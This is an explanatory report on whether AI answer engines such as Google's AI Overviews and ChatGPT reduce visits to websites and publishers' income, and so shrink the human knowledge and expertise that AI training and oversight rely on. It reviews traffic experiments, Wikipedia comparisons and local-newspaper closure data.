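# Whether AI answer engines erode the human expertise that AI training and oversight depend on

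## The claim and the steps it depends on

An answer engine is a search product or chatbot that composes an answer from sources instead of only listing links to them. Examples include ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google has shown on many search results pages since May 2024. By June 2026 AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, and AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search, had more than a billion.

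AI answer engines draw on the work of reporters, volunteers and specialists, and a reader who is satisfied with an answer has less reason to visit the page it came from. Publishers object to losing these visits. Some economists also argue that the loss of readers, or of people's reasons to learn, will shrink the supply of new human knowledge that developers need to train later AI systems. It could also leave fewer people who know enough to notice when those systems are wrong. The argument depends on claims about web traffic, the economics of publishing, machine learning and professional training, each of which needs its own evidence.

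### How an answer engine produces an answer

A traditional search engine ranks pages and leaves the user to read them and combine the information. An answer engine does both for the user. It still cites sources, but as Communications of the ACM's *Answer Engines Redefine Search* puts it, the need to visit them "is greatly reduced".

The information in the answer can come from two places, one of which is training. These products are built on large language models. Before releasing a model, a developer runs it over a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers so that it predicts the text better. Facts and habits of phrasing end up spread across those numbers. The text and other material used for this are called the training data. On its own, the model has no information about events that happened after the developer collected that data.

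The other is retrieval, which means looking up documents when someone asks a question and basing the answer on them. Google describes the procedure in its guidance to website owners. If someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the model generates several related searches, perhaps for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. Google's ranking systems fetch relevant pages from the search index, and the AI system uses the information on those pages to write a response with links. Retrieval uses publishers' pages heavily. Toshit Panigrahi, who runs TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms, told Communications of the ACM that a search index might crawl a publisher's articles 1,000 times a day, while AI applications might access them tens of thousands of times.

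OpenAI has one crawler for search and another for training, and website owners can control each independently, as Search Engine World explains. A newspaper can therefore appear in ChatGPT's search results while refusing to let its articles train the next model.

Losing human writers would affect retrieval sooner than training. Suppose the only reporter covering a town council leaves and nobody takes over. Retrieval is worse the next morning, when a resident who asks how the council voted gets the official minutes, if they are online, or an old article, or a guess. Training hardly changes, because the reporter's past articles are still in the archives and one person's output is a tiny share of the data. The damage to training builds up over years, as many such people stop writing, and it affects knowledge of whatever has changed or come to light in the meantime. For settled subjects, such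 as how to solve a quadratic equation, existing text may be enough indefinitely. Research on publishers who withdraw their material is consistent with this. *When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) reviews earlier work that found no harm to AI systems' general knowledge but some harm in specialised fields when major publishers withdrew.

### The exchange of content for visits

For most of the web's history, sites let search engines copy their pages because the search engines sent them readers. In Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025), Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, described Google's side of the deal as "let us copy your content for search, and we'll send you traffic". Sites could make money from those visits through advertisements or subscriptions, and writers for sites that wanted neither still had the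 pleasure of being read. Google also supplied many of the tools for placing advertisements and counting readers. Prince was not neutral, since he was announcing that Cloudflare would block AI crawlers by default unless they paid, but publishers and computer scientists describe the arrangement similarly.

Nobody signed this contract, which Peyronnet calls "implicit". It held because an ordinary results page showed only a headline and a line or two of text, so the reader usually had to click to get the substance. Each such click is a referral, a visit to a website that begins in a search engine, chatbot or other site. An answer engine still needs the publisher's text but gives the reader the substance directly. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) points out that the content has become more valuable to the answer engine, which cannot produce a grounded answer without it, just as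 the publisher's return in visits has almost disappeared.

The change began before language models. Zero-click searches, in which the user clicks no link, were already common when Google started showing sports scores and short facts above its results. Since then, the range of questions that a results page can answer has grown.

How much publishers stand to lose depends on how far they relied on the old exchange. TollBit reports that in the first quarter of 2025, Google's traditional search supplied 85% of external referrals to publishers' sites, while AI search engines supplied 0.04%, far too little to replace even a modest loss from Google. Advertising is the most direct link between visits and income, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found visible advertisements on 50.6% of the 61,212 pages that AI Overviews cited over 40 days. Sport accounted for a third of all citations and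 entertainment for another sixth, so much of the exposed income supports match reports and celebrity news. Losing that income would matter less to human expertise than losing a court reporter or a medical writer.

### From a lost visit to a missing expert

The claim is that AI answers reduce visits to websites, and that fewer visits reduce the income or motivation of the people behind those sites. Fewer people would then produce knowledge, so later models would learn from poorer material and have fewer experts to check them.

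The first step is unlikely to hold equally for all sites. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), which draws on browsing records, concludes that sites are most likely to lose visitors when an answer can give people what they came for, and least likely when the site's value lies in taking part or buying something. A dictionary, for example, is at more risk than a booking site. A site can rank high among those ChatGPT sends people to and still lose visitors overall, because it loses more from ordinary search than it gains from ChatGPT.

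The effect can shrink considerably at the second step. Suppose a newspaper gets half its visits from search, and AI answers remove a third of those. Its total visits fall by a sixth. If half its revenue moves in proportion to visits, and the rest comes from print and existing subscribers, revenue falls by a twelfth, or about 8%. That is much smaller than the one-third drop in search visits, though it could still close a paper that was already losing money. Volunteer sites have no such revenue to lose, so the worry there is that contributors will lose motivation. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), a study of Wikipedia, suggests that a smaller audience may weaken the visibility and recognition that lead people to write. Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, say that fewer visitors probably means fewer contributors.

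The third step concerns knowledge producers, meaning people or organisations that find out or explain something new and publish it. Examples include a reporter at a planning hearing, a programmer who works out why software fails and posts the fix, a Wikipedia editor who assembles a reliable account from scattered sources, and an archive that catalogues its holdings. A site that rewords other people's articles does not count. Google makes a similar distinction when it advises site owners to publish first-hand accounts, such as one family's reasons for waiving a house inspection, rather than "commodity content" such as "7 Tips for First-Time Homebuyers". If AI answers put only the rewording sites out of business, traffic would fall sharply but very little knowledge would be lost.

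In Peyronnet's model, publishers that lose income may produce less, switch to perishable material such as live feeds, or block crawlers and rely on subscriptions and licences. Subscribers can still read an investigation that a paywall hides from crawlers, so blocking crawlers deprives AI systems of material without reducing what paying readers know.

After this step the chain divides. On the training branch, later models have less new human writing to learn from, and more of their training data is AI-generated. Communications of the ACM's *Will AI Destroy the World Wide Web* reports that language models use public web pages as raw data, and that people increasingly fill those pages with the models' output. The feared result is model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier ones.

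The oversight branch concerns people, or tools that people can trust, checking AI systems and their output with the power to correct them. Much of that work needs domain experts, people whose training lets them judge whether work in a field is right without relying on the AI that produced it. These experts overlap with knowledge producers but are not the same group. A hospital pathologist who never publishes can catch an AI system's misreading of a tissue sample, and a fall in web traffic will not put that pathologist out of work. Lost visits would reduce the number of experts only if publishing is part of how people become experts or earn a living. That is plausible for science journalists and for programmers who learned by answering strangers' questions, but much less plausible for surgeons.

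Two other mechanisms, if either is strong, could shrink the supply of experts even if publishers kept all their readers. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) describe the first in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. Someone who studies how to invest learns about stocks and bonds in general and about their own tolerance for risk, and some of that general knowledge spreads to others. An AI system that gives good personal advice removes much of the reason to study. People may decide as well as before, or better, but they add less to the shared knowledge that everyone else and the AI systems draw on. For the second mechanism, the paper cites a model by Ide (2025) in which firms automate entry-level tasks, interrupting how experienced workers pass unwritten know-how to novices.

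The steps so far describe a decline that could level off. It becomes a loop only if the damage at the end of the chain reinforces the cause at the beginning, which may not happen. Worse AI answers might send people back to original sources, which would restore some of the visits. For the loop to close, the alternatives have to get worse as well. *AI and the Collapse of the www* (Chan, 2026) proposes that this could happen because search engines also use visits to judge which sources are good, so fewer visits weaken ordinary search and push people further towards AI. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a loop in which a smaller stock of shared knowledge makes study less rewarding, so people study even less. A shortage of experts could also reinforce the decline, since users who never hear of an error have no reason to stop trusting the system that made it.

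### Who makes the argument and who doubts it

Publishers and their allies have concentrated on the first step. Radsch, in *No Cure Without Evidence?* (2026), cites an experiment by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen as proof that AI Overviews take visits from publishers without making search measurably better for users. Her argument is meant for competition regulators and doesn't depend on the loss harming AI models. Economists have argued for the later steps, mostly in theory. Chan shows that a platform that gives too little weight to future content can let information that is costly to produce fall below the level at which it renews itself on the open web, even when the answers are accurate and users behave rationally. The economist Thiemo Fetzer shares the worry about incentives and, in his *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, connects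 it to concerns he had raised in early 2025. Theoretical models like Chan's establish that the chain is coherent under stated assumptions, which are open to dispute. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that Acemoglu and colleagues leave out overlapping generations, which in her view would change their results on stability.

Google disputes the first step. Reid (2025), the company's head of search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over a year. She added that visits in which the user does not quickly turn back had risen slightly, and that readers were moving towards forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand accounts. If she is right, some producers have gained the clicks that others lost, but a podcast's gains do not help a newspaper pay its reporters. On 1 December 2026 Google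 added that its AI features send "billions of clicks" to the web each week. It also stated, as quoted by Schwartz (2026) in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, that half of the sites appearing daily in those features get a higher click-through rate there than in search overall.

A click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of times Google showed the link. Publishers cannot use it to work out how many readers would have come without the AI answer, as Wilson-Beales (2026) also notes in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*. On most of the sites he checked, which he does not present as a fair sample, the rate in AI features was lower than the overall rate. Google's click totals are no easier to test. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q2* contrasts the company's published search revenue of $63.27 billion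 for the second quarter of 2026 with its click figures, which are no more exact than "billions".

A different doubt, about the training branch, is that developers may come to need less public writing, because they can pay people to write for them, license private archives or use synthetic data, which AI models generate. Acemoglu and colleagues consider synthetic data in an extension of their model. Their main results hold unless such data can fully replace human effort. If it can, some general knowledge remains even in the worst case. The prospects surely differ by field. In programming and mathematics, a computer can run a program or check a formal proof, so a model can produce its own exercises and learn from the ones that pass. But computation cannot reveal what a mayor told a contractor over lunch. Peyronnet also mentions a more hopeful model as a counterpoint to his own. In that model,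 AI takes over the easy tasks, and training on what users contribute can raise the overall quality of shared knowledge.

Each step would fail on a different kind of finding.

| Step | Finding that would break it |
|---|---|
| AI answers reduce visits | Sites get as many visits as they would have had without the answers |
| Fewer visits reduce income or motivation | Subscriptions, licences or donations make up the lost income, and volunteers stay as active with a smaller audience |
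| Fewer people produce knowledge | Publishers cut reworded material and keep their reporters, or the number of producers fell for reasons unrelated to AI |
| Later models learn from poorer material (training branch) | Models trained on less new human writing do equally well on recent and specialised questions |
| Fewer experts remain to check AI (oversight branch) | New experts keep arriving in the same numbers and with the same skill, or reliable checking turns out not to need them |
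| The decline feeds on itself (loop) | Worse answers send users back to original sources, or AI companies start paying for new work before the supply has fallen far |

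## How much traffic AI answers take from websites

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on Google users in the United States, the most direct test of whether AI answers reduce visits to websites. Most other researchers have compared searches with and without an AI overview, or traffic before and after Google introduced the feature. With either method, a difference in traffic can have causes other than the overview.

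### Hiding overviews at random

Agarwal and Sen recruited people in January 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays study participants. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer. They installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, clicks and visits for two weeks. The extension left Google's results pages unchanged for 396 people, chosen at random. For another 374, it deleted any AI Overview and moved the other results up. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure. The extension sent a third group of 295 people to AI Mode, for a total of 1,065 participants.

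When a search triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, while people for whom the extension hid it clicked 0.61 times. The overview therefore removed 38% of these "organic" (unpaid) clicks, even after counting clicks on links inside the overview. On searches that triggered no overview, the extension had nothing to hide, and the two groups clicked at about the same rate, 0.63 and 0.66 times per search. A large gap there would have suggested that the groups differed in some other way.

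Those figures come from the April 2026 draft. Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes the new version. It includes the same participants but about 2,000 fewer searches, and the estimated loss is slightly higher, at 39.8%.

| | April draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Searches in the two main groups | 70,132 | 68,089 |
| Share of searches that triggered an overview | about 42% | about 41% |
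| Clicks per affected search, overview shown | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Clicks per affected search, overview hidden | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Fall in clicks | 38% | 39.8% |
| Affected searches with no click, overview shown | 72% | 73% |
| Affected searches with no click, overview hidden | 54% | 54% |

In the revision, informational searches, which made up 71% of the total, lost an average of 0.26 clicks each when an overview appeared. Searches for a particular website or for something to buy showed no detectable loss, but there were too few of them for a precise estimate.

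Overviews at the top of the page, where Google puts more than 80% of them, accounted for almost all of the effect. Below these overviews, clicks on the first ordinary result fell by nearly half, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. This may partly explain why search-marketing companies, which often track only top-ranked pages, report bigger losses. Ahrefs, for example, put the loss for those pages at 58% in February 2026. Moving overviews down the page might not bring the clicks back, because Google chooses the position and may put overviews lower on searches where people would click anyway.

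After the two weeks, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google at about 4 out of 5 and gave nearly identical ratings for the quality of information and the ease of finding it. But the survey asked about Google search in general, and a general rating could easily stay the same even if people saved a few seconds on some searches.

The sample leaves out phones, and people who do paid online studies may search differently from everyone else. It is also smaller than the registered plan of about 1,500 participants (Agarwal and Sen, 2026, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*). The shortfall hardly matters for an effect as large as the one on organic clicks, but it weakens the findings of no effect, such as the one on ad clicks.

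People in the AI Mode group clicked through to outside sites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 times in the group using ordinary Google. The gap per question is probably wider, because Agarwal and Sen counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search. But many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or added another that forced Google to show plain web results. Those who stayed may click differently from those who left, so Agarwal and Sen treat the result as exploratory. Even those who stayed rated their satisfaction more than a point lower than the control group did. Nobody in the AI Mode group had chosen to use it, and people who do choose it may well like it better.

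### The loss across all searches

The 38% loss applies only to searches with an overview, which were about 42% of the total. The loss across all searches is therefore roughly 16% of organic clicks (0.42 × 0.38), assuming that searches with an overview would otherwise draw as many clicks as the rest. That assumption is close to true in this experiment, where affected searches drew 0.61 clicks each with the overview hidden and other searches drew 0.63 to 0.66. The June figures also give a loss of roughly 16%.

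Counting total clicks per person gives a slightly lower figure. Over two weeks, people using ordinary Google averaged about 51 clicks to outside websites. People without overviews averaged 7.6 more on the affected searches, which implies that overviews reduced clicks to outside websites by about 13%. The two figures differ partly because the group without overviews made, by chance, about five fewer searches per person.

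The newspaper in the earlier example gets half its visits from search, so losing 16% of search visits would mean losing 8% of all visits and, on the same revenue assumptions, 4% of income. A real newspaper might lose less, because overviews are comparatively rare on news searches, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. If Google showed overviews on 60% of all searches, with the same loss on each of those searches, the average loss of search visits would rise to 23%.

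*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, puts Wikipedia's loss at only about 5%, although it might be expected to lose more than the average site because it answers the kind of factual question that triggers an overview. Google made overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but did not begin to do so in the European Union until early 2025, so they compared Wikipedia articles across languages. They tracked monthly visits from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024 for about 500,000 articles that exist in both English and German, and a similar set in English and French. After May, visits to the English articles fell 5.45% relative to the German versions and 4.82% relative to the French, or about 100 million fewer visits a month.

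Much of the gap between 5% and 16% arises because the 5% figure includes visits that AI overviews could not have affected. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and the data combine Google, which has about 90% of the search market, with its competitors. Overviews could therefore have affected only about 36% of the visits when the rollout began. A 5% fall across all visits would be a fall of about 14% among those. This estimate is rough and probably too high for the later months, when Google was extending overviews to readers in other countries.

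The 14% figure looks rather large for 2024. If each overview removes 38% of clicks, Google would have had to show one on more than a third of the searches that would otherwise have led to Wikipedia. In audits that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite, overviews appeared on about 18% of all Google searches. Factual questions trigger them more often than most searches do, so more than a third is possible. Wikipedia's data do not record when an overview appeared, so nobody can check the actual share.

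The estimate also depends on the comparison language. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gave a fall of 16.5%, which the authors treat as evidence that traffic fell, but not of how much. They also found that the result holds as long as other causes moved the English and German editions apart by no more than 40% of the largest shift between them before May 2024.

Both studies find an effect in the same direction, and their estimates of its size are not far apart once exposure is taken into account. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan add that the experiment's volunteers were relatively active and knowledgeable users, which might also have made its estimate larger.

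### Chatbots as a substitute for search

A chatbot can reduce visits to websites by answering users without sending them to a site, and by replacing Google searches that would have sent them to one. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, by Shi, Gu and Zhu, examines both effects using the desktop browsing records of US households from October 2024 to July 2025. In these records, 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to at least one visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit to an outside website from it. The sites that got visitors from ChatGPT were disproportionately reference, academic and technical ones. Sites funded by advertising received a share of ChatGPT's referrals that was 27.5 percentage points smaller than their share of Google's.

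The two percentages have different units. A ChatGPT session can contain many questions, so its rate would probably be even lower if counted per question. But people also use ChatGPT to draft letters or do calculations, which takes no visits away from websites. The low rate therefore means lost visits only to the extent that people use ChatGPT instead of searching.

In *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) examined whether chatbots replaced web searches among 2,041 people who began using a chatbot regularly between December 2022 and December 2023. They compared people who had started with people who would start later, to avoid comparing enthusiasts with people who never took up chatbots. Little changed for about 20 weeks, but then searches on Google and other conventional engines settled more than 20% below their earlier level. People asked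 search engines fewer questions but typed in website names as often as before.

Visits to the 500 biggest sites held steady. UCLA Anderson Review reports that traffic fell by 41.8% at the smallest sites, about 4.5 million of them, which together receive a quarter of all traffic. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, also lost visits, while traffic to Wikipedia and Reddit did not change significantly.

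These losses were tiny for the web as a whole at the time. The adopters were fewer than 3% of the regularly active people in the data, so if they searched as much as everyone else, a one-fifth drop in their searches would have cut total searches by about 0.6%. Almost none of the chatbots they used could search the web. By November 2026, ChatGPT's search volume, counting only requests that trigger a web search, had reached a fifth of Google's, according to an OpenAI figure that Shi, Gu and Zhu cite.

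Researchers disagree about whether chatbots replace searching or prompt more of it. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found a short-lived rise in searching after people adopted chatbots. Shi, Gu and Zhu found both patterns in the same households. Searches rose for the first few weeks after a household took up ChatGPT, then fell, and by weeks 20 to 30 were about 39% below their earlier average. That drop is larger than the one Padilla and colleagues found, but the study covered only 1,008 households, and the households chose when to start using ChatGPT. A household might start when it begins a job hunt and search less once the hunt is over.

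Shi, Gu and Zhu therefore looked for a change that users had not chosen. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Households that already used ChatGPT without an account then used it more, but their conventional searching showed no detectable overall change. Among those that had searched less to begin with, conventional searching fell by 35.8%. This is better evidence of cause than the adoption figures, and it suggests that the effect on searching varies widely between households.

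### Google's reply

In August 2025, Reid wrote that total clicks from Google were "relatively stable", which she attributed to people searching more because AI could answer more kinds of question. That is arithmetically possible. If overviews remove 16% of clicks per search, about 19% more searches would restore the total.

Agarwal and Sen found no sign that overviews lead people to search more, but they could not rule it out. People with ordinary Google made about 98 searches each in two weeks, five more than people without overviews, and the margin of error on that difference was about 17 either way. An increase large enough to cancel the lost clicks would have been about 16 searches, which that margin does not rule out. The click totals are firmer evidence because they already reflect any change in how often people searched, and on the affected searches they were clearly higher when the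 extension hid the overviews. However, two weeks is too short to show whether people gradually get used to searching more.

Even if total clicks held steady, AI overviews could still be reducing traffic to websites, since clicks might otherwise have grown. Critics told Press Gazette that any stability mostly benefits very large sites such as Reddit and Google's own YouTube.

The revised experiment does not support the idea that overviews caused the better click quality Reid reported. To do that, overviews would have to remove mainly the visits that ended almost at once. But with and without overviews, people who clicked were about equally likely to press the back button or leave within ten seconds, and they spent about as long on the page. Agarwal and Sen also found that links inside overviews accounted for only about 8% of clicks. Average click quality across Google may still have risen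 for other reasons.

Google has also disputed a study by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, which tracked the searches of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of those without. Google called the method flawed and the set of searches skewed. The objection is reasonable in principle, because people may seldom click on results for the kinds of questions that trigger a summary, even when none appears. But in Agarwal and Sen's data, when AI overviews were hidden, searches that would normally show one drew nearly as many clicks as other searches.

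### Falling visits to news sites

Publishers more often point to the fall in their total traffic. Tobitt (2026), in *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third*, found that total monthly visits to the 50 biggest news sites in the United States fell 37%, from 4.9 billion in July 2024 to 3.1 billion in July 2026. The real decline may be steeper, because the list is of the biggest sites in 2026 and omits any that shrank enough to drop off it. Rijo (2026), in *NYT traffic gains 11% as only 10 of top 50 English-language news*, reported that only 10 of the 50 biggest English-language news sites grew in October 2026. The Indian site News18 lost 58% of its visits.

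Rankings like these rely on estimates from Similarweb. According to Press Gazette, the company combines figures that some sites share with data from people's devices and other sources. A Similarweb chart in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows traffic to top US news sites falling 30%, from about 68 million visits in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. These figures can't be monthly totals, because the New York Times alone had 406 million visits in July 2026, but they may be averages per site. The percentage is still usable if the chart's unit stayed the same throughout, though the presidential election in November 2024 may have raised the starting figure.

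Traffic estimates can also depend on which tracker supplies the data. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) estimated that publishers lost 23.1% of their visits after blocking AI crawlers, based on Similarweb's data, or 13.9%, based on Comscore's.

Even an accurate trend would not show how much of the fall AI caused. Visits in Tobitt's three-year series peaked in July 2024, during an election campaign. Measured from July 2023, when the 50 sites had 4 billion visits, the decline is about 22%. Readers were also moving to social media and individual writers during this period. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the marketing agency Seer Interactive found that click-through rates fell 41% in a year even on searches with no overview, so something besides overviews was reducing clicks on those searches.

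Projecting a trend forward is even riskier. Reeves (2026) reports in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* that Google referrals to eight British publishing groups fell by 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. The headline's projection that traffic will halve by the third quarter of 2027 assumes that referrals keep falling by 7.1% every quarter until then.

Tobitt's breakdown suggests that most of the visits American news sites lost had not come from search. Search supplied 32% of visits to the 50 sites in 2024 and 30% in 2026, so visits from everywhere else fell by about 35%, nearly as fast as the 42% fall in search visits. Search accounted for only a little over a third of the 1.8 billion monthly visits lost. If overviews took 16% of the search visits these sites had in July 2024, that would be about 250 million a month, or a seventh of the total decline.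 Chatbots may have taken more visits, including some from readers who used to go straight to a news site, but generative AI supplied only 0.4% of the 50 sites' traffic in July 2026.

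## How much of the loss of newspapers and reporters is due to AI

Lost visits reduce the supply of knowledge only if they cost publishers money and the publishers then employ fewer reporters. Local newspapers in the United States are the best-documented place to look for this, because researchers at Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, count them county by county every year. Their October 2026 report describes an industry in serious trouble, but most of the damage came before AI answers.

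### Local news in October 2026

Between July 2025 and August 2026, 170 American newspapers closed or merged, according to the Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). About 5,400 are left, most of them weeklies, compared with nearly 9,000 in 2004. Another 26 counties, mainly in the Midwest, became news deserts, with no locally based source of news. That was the largest one-year rise in at least five years and brought the total to 238, or about one county in thirteen.

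The rise in closures is less certain than the rise in news deserts. *Local TV's chokehold makes newspapers look competitive* (Fischer, 2026) compares the latest count of 170 closures with 148 a year earlier, an increase of about 15%. But Medill's 2025 report counted 136 closures (Poynter, 2025), so the 148 may include mergers or later corrections. The latest count also seems to cover more than a year. If it covers the full 14 months from the start of July to the end of August, the rate is about 146 closures per 12 months, almost the same as the earlier 148.

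Medill's 2025 report found that newspapers had lost 7% of their jobs in a year and more than three-quarters, or over 270,000, since 2005. *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) says that employment has kept falling. These figures cover all newspaper employees, including people who sell advertisements or run the presses.

The Local Journalist Index is a closer measure of reporting. Its producers are Rebuild Local News, a coalition that campaigns for policies to support local journalism, and Muck Rack, which sells software to public relations teams. They estimate the number of full-time-equivalent local journalists from how often each person publishes, for what kind of outlet and about which places. Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026) reports an average of 7.8 such journalists per 100,000 residents, down 81% from roughly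 40 in 2002. The 2025 figure was 8.2, but the method has changed since then, and both organisations warn against reading much into the difference.

Newspapers have lost readers both in print and online. Daily circulation fell from between 50 and 60 million around 2000 to just over 15 million (Fortune, 2025). Traffic to local newspapers' sites has dropped by 50% (Editor and Publisher, *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report*, 2026), over a period of four years according to a Japanese trade report (久遠, *米国のニュース砂漠、1年で26郡増加で238郡に 新聞170紙が閉鎖・統合*, 2026). A year earlier, Medill had found that traffic to the 100 largest papers' sites fell by more than 45% over four years (What Works, *Digital startups are a bright spot*, 2025). That decline began around 2021, about three years before Google launched AI Overviews.

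New outlets replace some of the lost papers and jobs. Medill found 75 local news startups in the past year and 287 since 2022, most of them digital. Some are substantial. The Baltimore Banner, for example, launched in 2022 and has 100 journalists and 82,000 paying subscribers. But most startups open in or near cities, while the places that recently became news deserts are largely rural. Medill's director wrote in *The State of Local News 2025* (2025) that digital sites "don't come close" to making up for the losses.

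### Causes that came before AI

For much of the twentieth century, American newspapers had little competition for classified advertisements for jobs, flats and used cars. According to the industry's trade association, these brought in $19.6 billion in 2000, about 40% of newspapers' print advertising income. By 2010 that had fallen to $5.6 billion. A recession accounts for some of the fall, but websites also offered the same service for little or nothing.

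The best known of these was Craigslist, which started in San Francisco in 1995 and opened in other cities at different times, so economists could compare newspapers in places that already had it with newspapers in places that did not. *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets* (Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu, 2014) also compared newspapers that depended heavily on classifieds with those that depended on them less, treating a newspaper as dependent if it had a classified-advertising manager. After Craigslist arrived, the more dependent newspapers cut their classified rates by 20.7% relative to the others. They also raised subscription prices by 3.3%, lost 4.4% of their circulation and charged 3.1% less for display ads. Seamans and Zhu estimated that people placing classified ads saved $5 billion between 2000 and 2007, much of which would otherwise have gone to newspapers.

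*The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Milena Djourelova, Ruben Durante and Gregory Martin, 2024) examines how the spread of Craigslist between 1995 and 2009 affected newsrooms. Like Seamans and Zhu, it compares newspapers by their earlier reliance on classified ads. The more exposed newspapers cut newsroom and management staff, and editors who covered politics were especially likely to lose their jobs. These newspapers then published less political news and lost readers. This is good evidence that a website can reduce the amount of reporting by taking newspapers' income, even if it produces no news itself. But Craigslist took income directly, while answer engines take visits, which are worth much more to some publishers than to others.

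More recent closures have several causes. Medill's researchers describe small owners "already operating on a knife's edge" when newsprint prices rose by nearly 18% in a year, about five times the rate of inflation. By April 2026 only one newsprint producer was left in the country. Analysts expect newspaper revenue to fall by about 5% in 2026, largely because print advertising is shrinking and digital income is growing more slowly. Other papers closed because their owners wanted to retire and could not find a buyer. Zach Metzger, who directs the count, told ReportEarth in *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025* that independent papers are small businesses and that 2025 was a hard year to run a small business.

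Chains and investment firms have also cut newsrooms, often while carrying heavy debts, but they now play a smaller part in closures than they once did. Fischer reports that the ten largest newspaper companies accounted for less than 10% of the past year's closures, midsize private chains for more than 40% and smaller independent owners for about a third. The big chains have mostly kept their titles open with fewer staff, and a count of closures doesn't include those staff cuts.

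### How much of the decline came before AI answers

Medill's 2025 and 2026 reports, which cover roughly the period since AI Overviews appeared in May 2024, list a total of 306 closures. That is about one in twelve of the papers lost since 2004. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 raises the share to about one in seven, assuming that papers closed between then and mid-2024 at the rate Medill reported in 2024, 130 a year.

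Closures haven't clearly sped up either. The country has lost an average of about 160 papers a year since 2004, after subtracting new ones, so losing 170 in a little over a year is close to normal. But there are fewer papers left to close, and the latest losses were about 3% of those that remained, compared with an average decline of 2.3% a year since 2004. If the count covers 14 months, the latest annual rate is about 2.6%.

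The number of news deserts did increase abruptly. There were about 150 in 2005, 206 in 2024 and 213 in 2025, according to PRSA's *As Newspapers Close, News Deserts Expand, Report Finds*, and the number then jumped to 238. But a county becomes a news desert only when it loses its last news source, and the Medill Local News Initiative reported in 2025 that another 1,524 counties had just one left. After two decades of closures, one more was enough to make any of these counties a desert, so a few decisions can produce a large jump. Paddock Publications, for instance, closed more than a dozen papers in June 2026, including the one in Anna, Illinois. Illinois had 30 of the 170 closures.

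Britain's newspapers were also shrinking several years before ChatGPT was released. The Cairncross Review (2019), an inquiry commissioned by the British government, reported that the number of full-time frontline journalists fell from an estimated 23,000 in 2007 to 17,000 a decade later. Print advertising income fell by 69% over a similar period. These figures include national papers, so they don't measure the decline in local reporting alone.

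### From lost visits to lost income

AI answers came too late to cause most of the decline, but they could still be making it worse. The method from the earlier newspaper example gives a rough estimate for other publishers.

A news site might get 40% of its visits from search and half its revenue from sources that rise and fall in proportion to visits, such as online advertising. A 16% fall in search visits, the estimated average effect of AI Overviews, would reduce its total visits by 6.4% and its revenue by 3.2%. If every search that leads to the site triggered an overview, the loss of search visits might be closer to 38%, which would reduce revenue by 7.6%.

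The table applies the same calculation to other publishers. The shares are illustrative.

| Publisher | Visits from search | Revenue that follows visits | Revenue lost if search visits fall 16% | Revenue lost if search visits fall 38% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice or product-review site | 80% | 90% | 11.5% | 27.4% |
| News site with mixed income | 40% | 50% | 3.2% | 7.6% |
| Daily paper funded mainly by subscribers | 30% | 20% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
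| Print weekly with a small website | 40% | 5% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

A print weekly funded by subscriptions, local shops' advertisements and official notices may lose little revenue when search visits fall. Even a 38% fall would reduce its revenue by only 0.8%. By comparison, an 18% rise in newsprint prices would raise its costs by 1.8% if paper makes up a tenth of them. Most of the papers that close are small ones like this, so AI Overviews are unlikely to explain most closures.

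Even the smaller loss could hurt the news site with mixed income. If its profit is 5% of revenue, losing 3.2% of revenue would take away nearly two-thirds of that profit, and losing 7.6% would leave it making a loss unless it cut costs. If the newsroom costs 40% of revenue and the owner offsets the entire lost revenue by cutting the newsroom budget, that budget would shrink by 8% to 19%. An owner who also cut printing, sales and management would cut fewer journalists.

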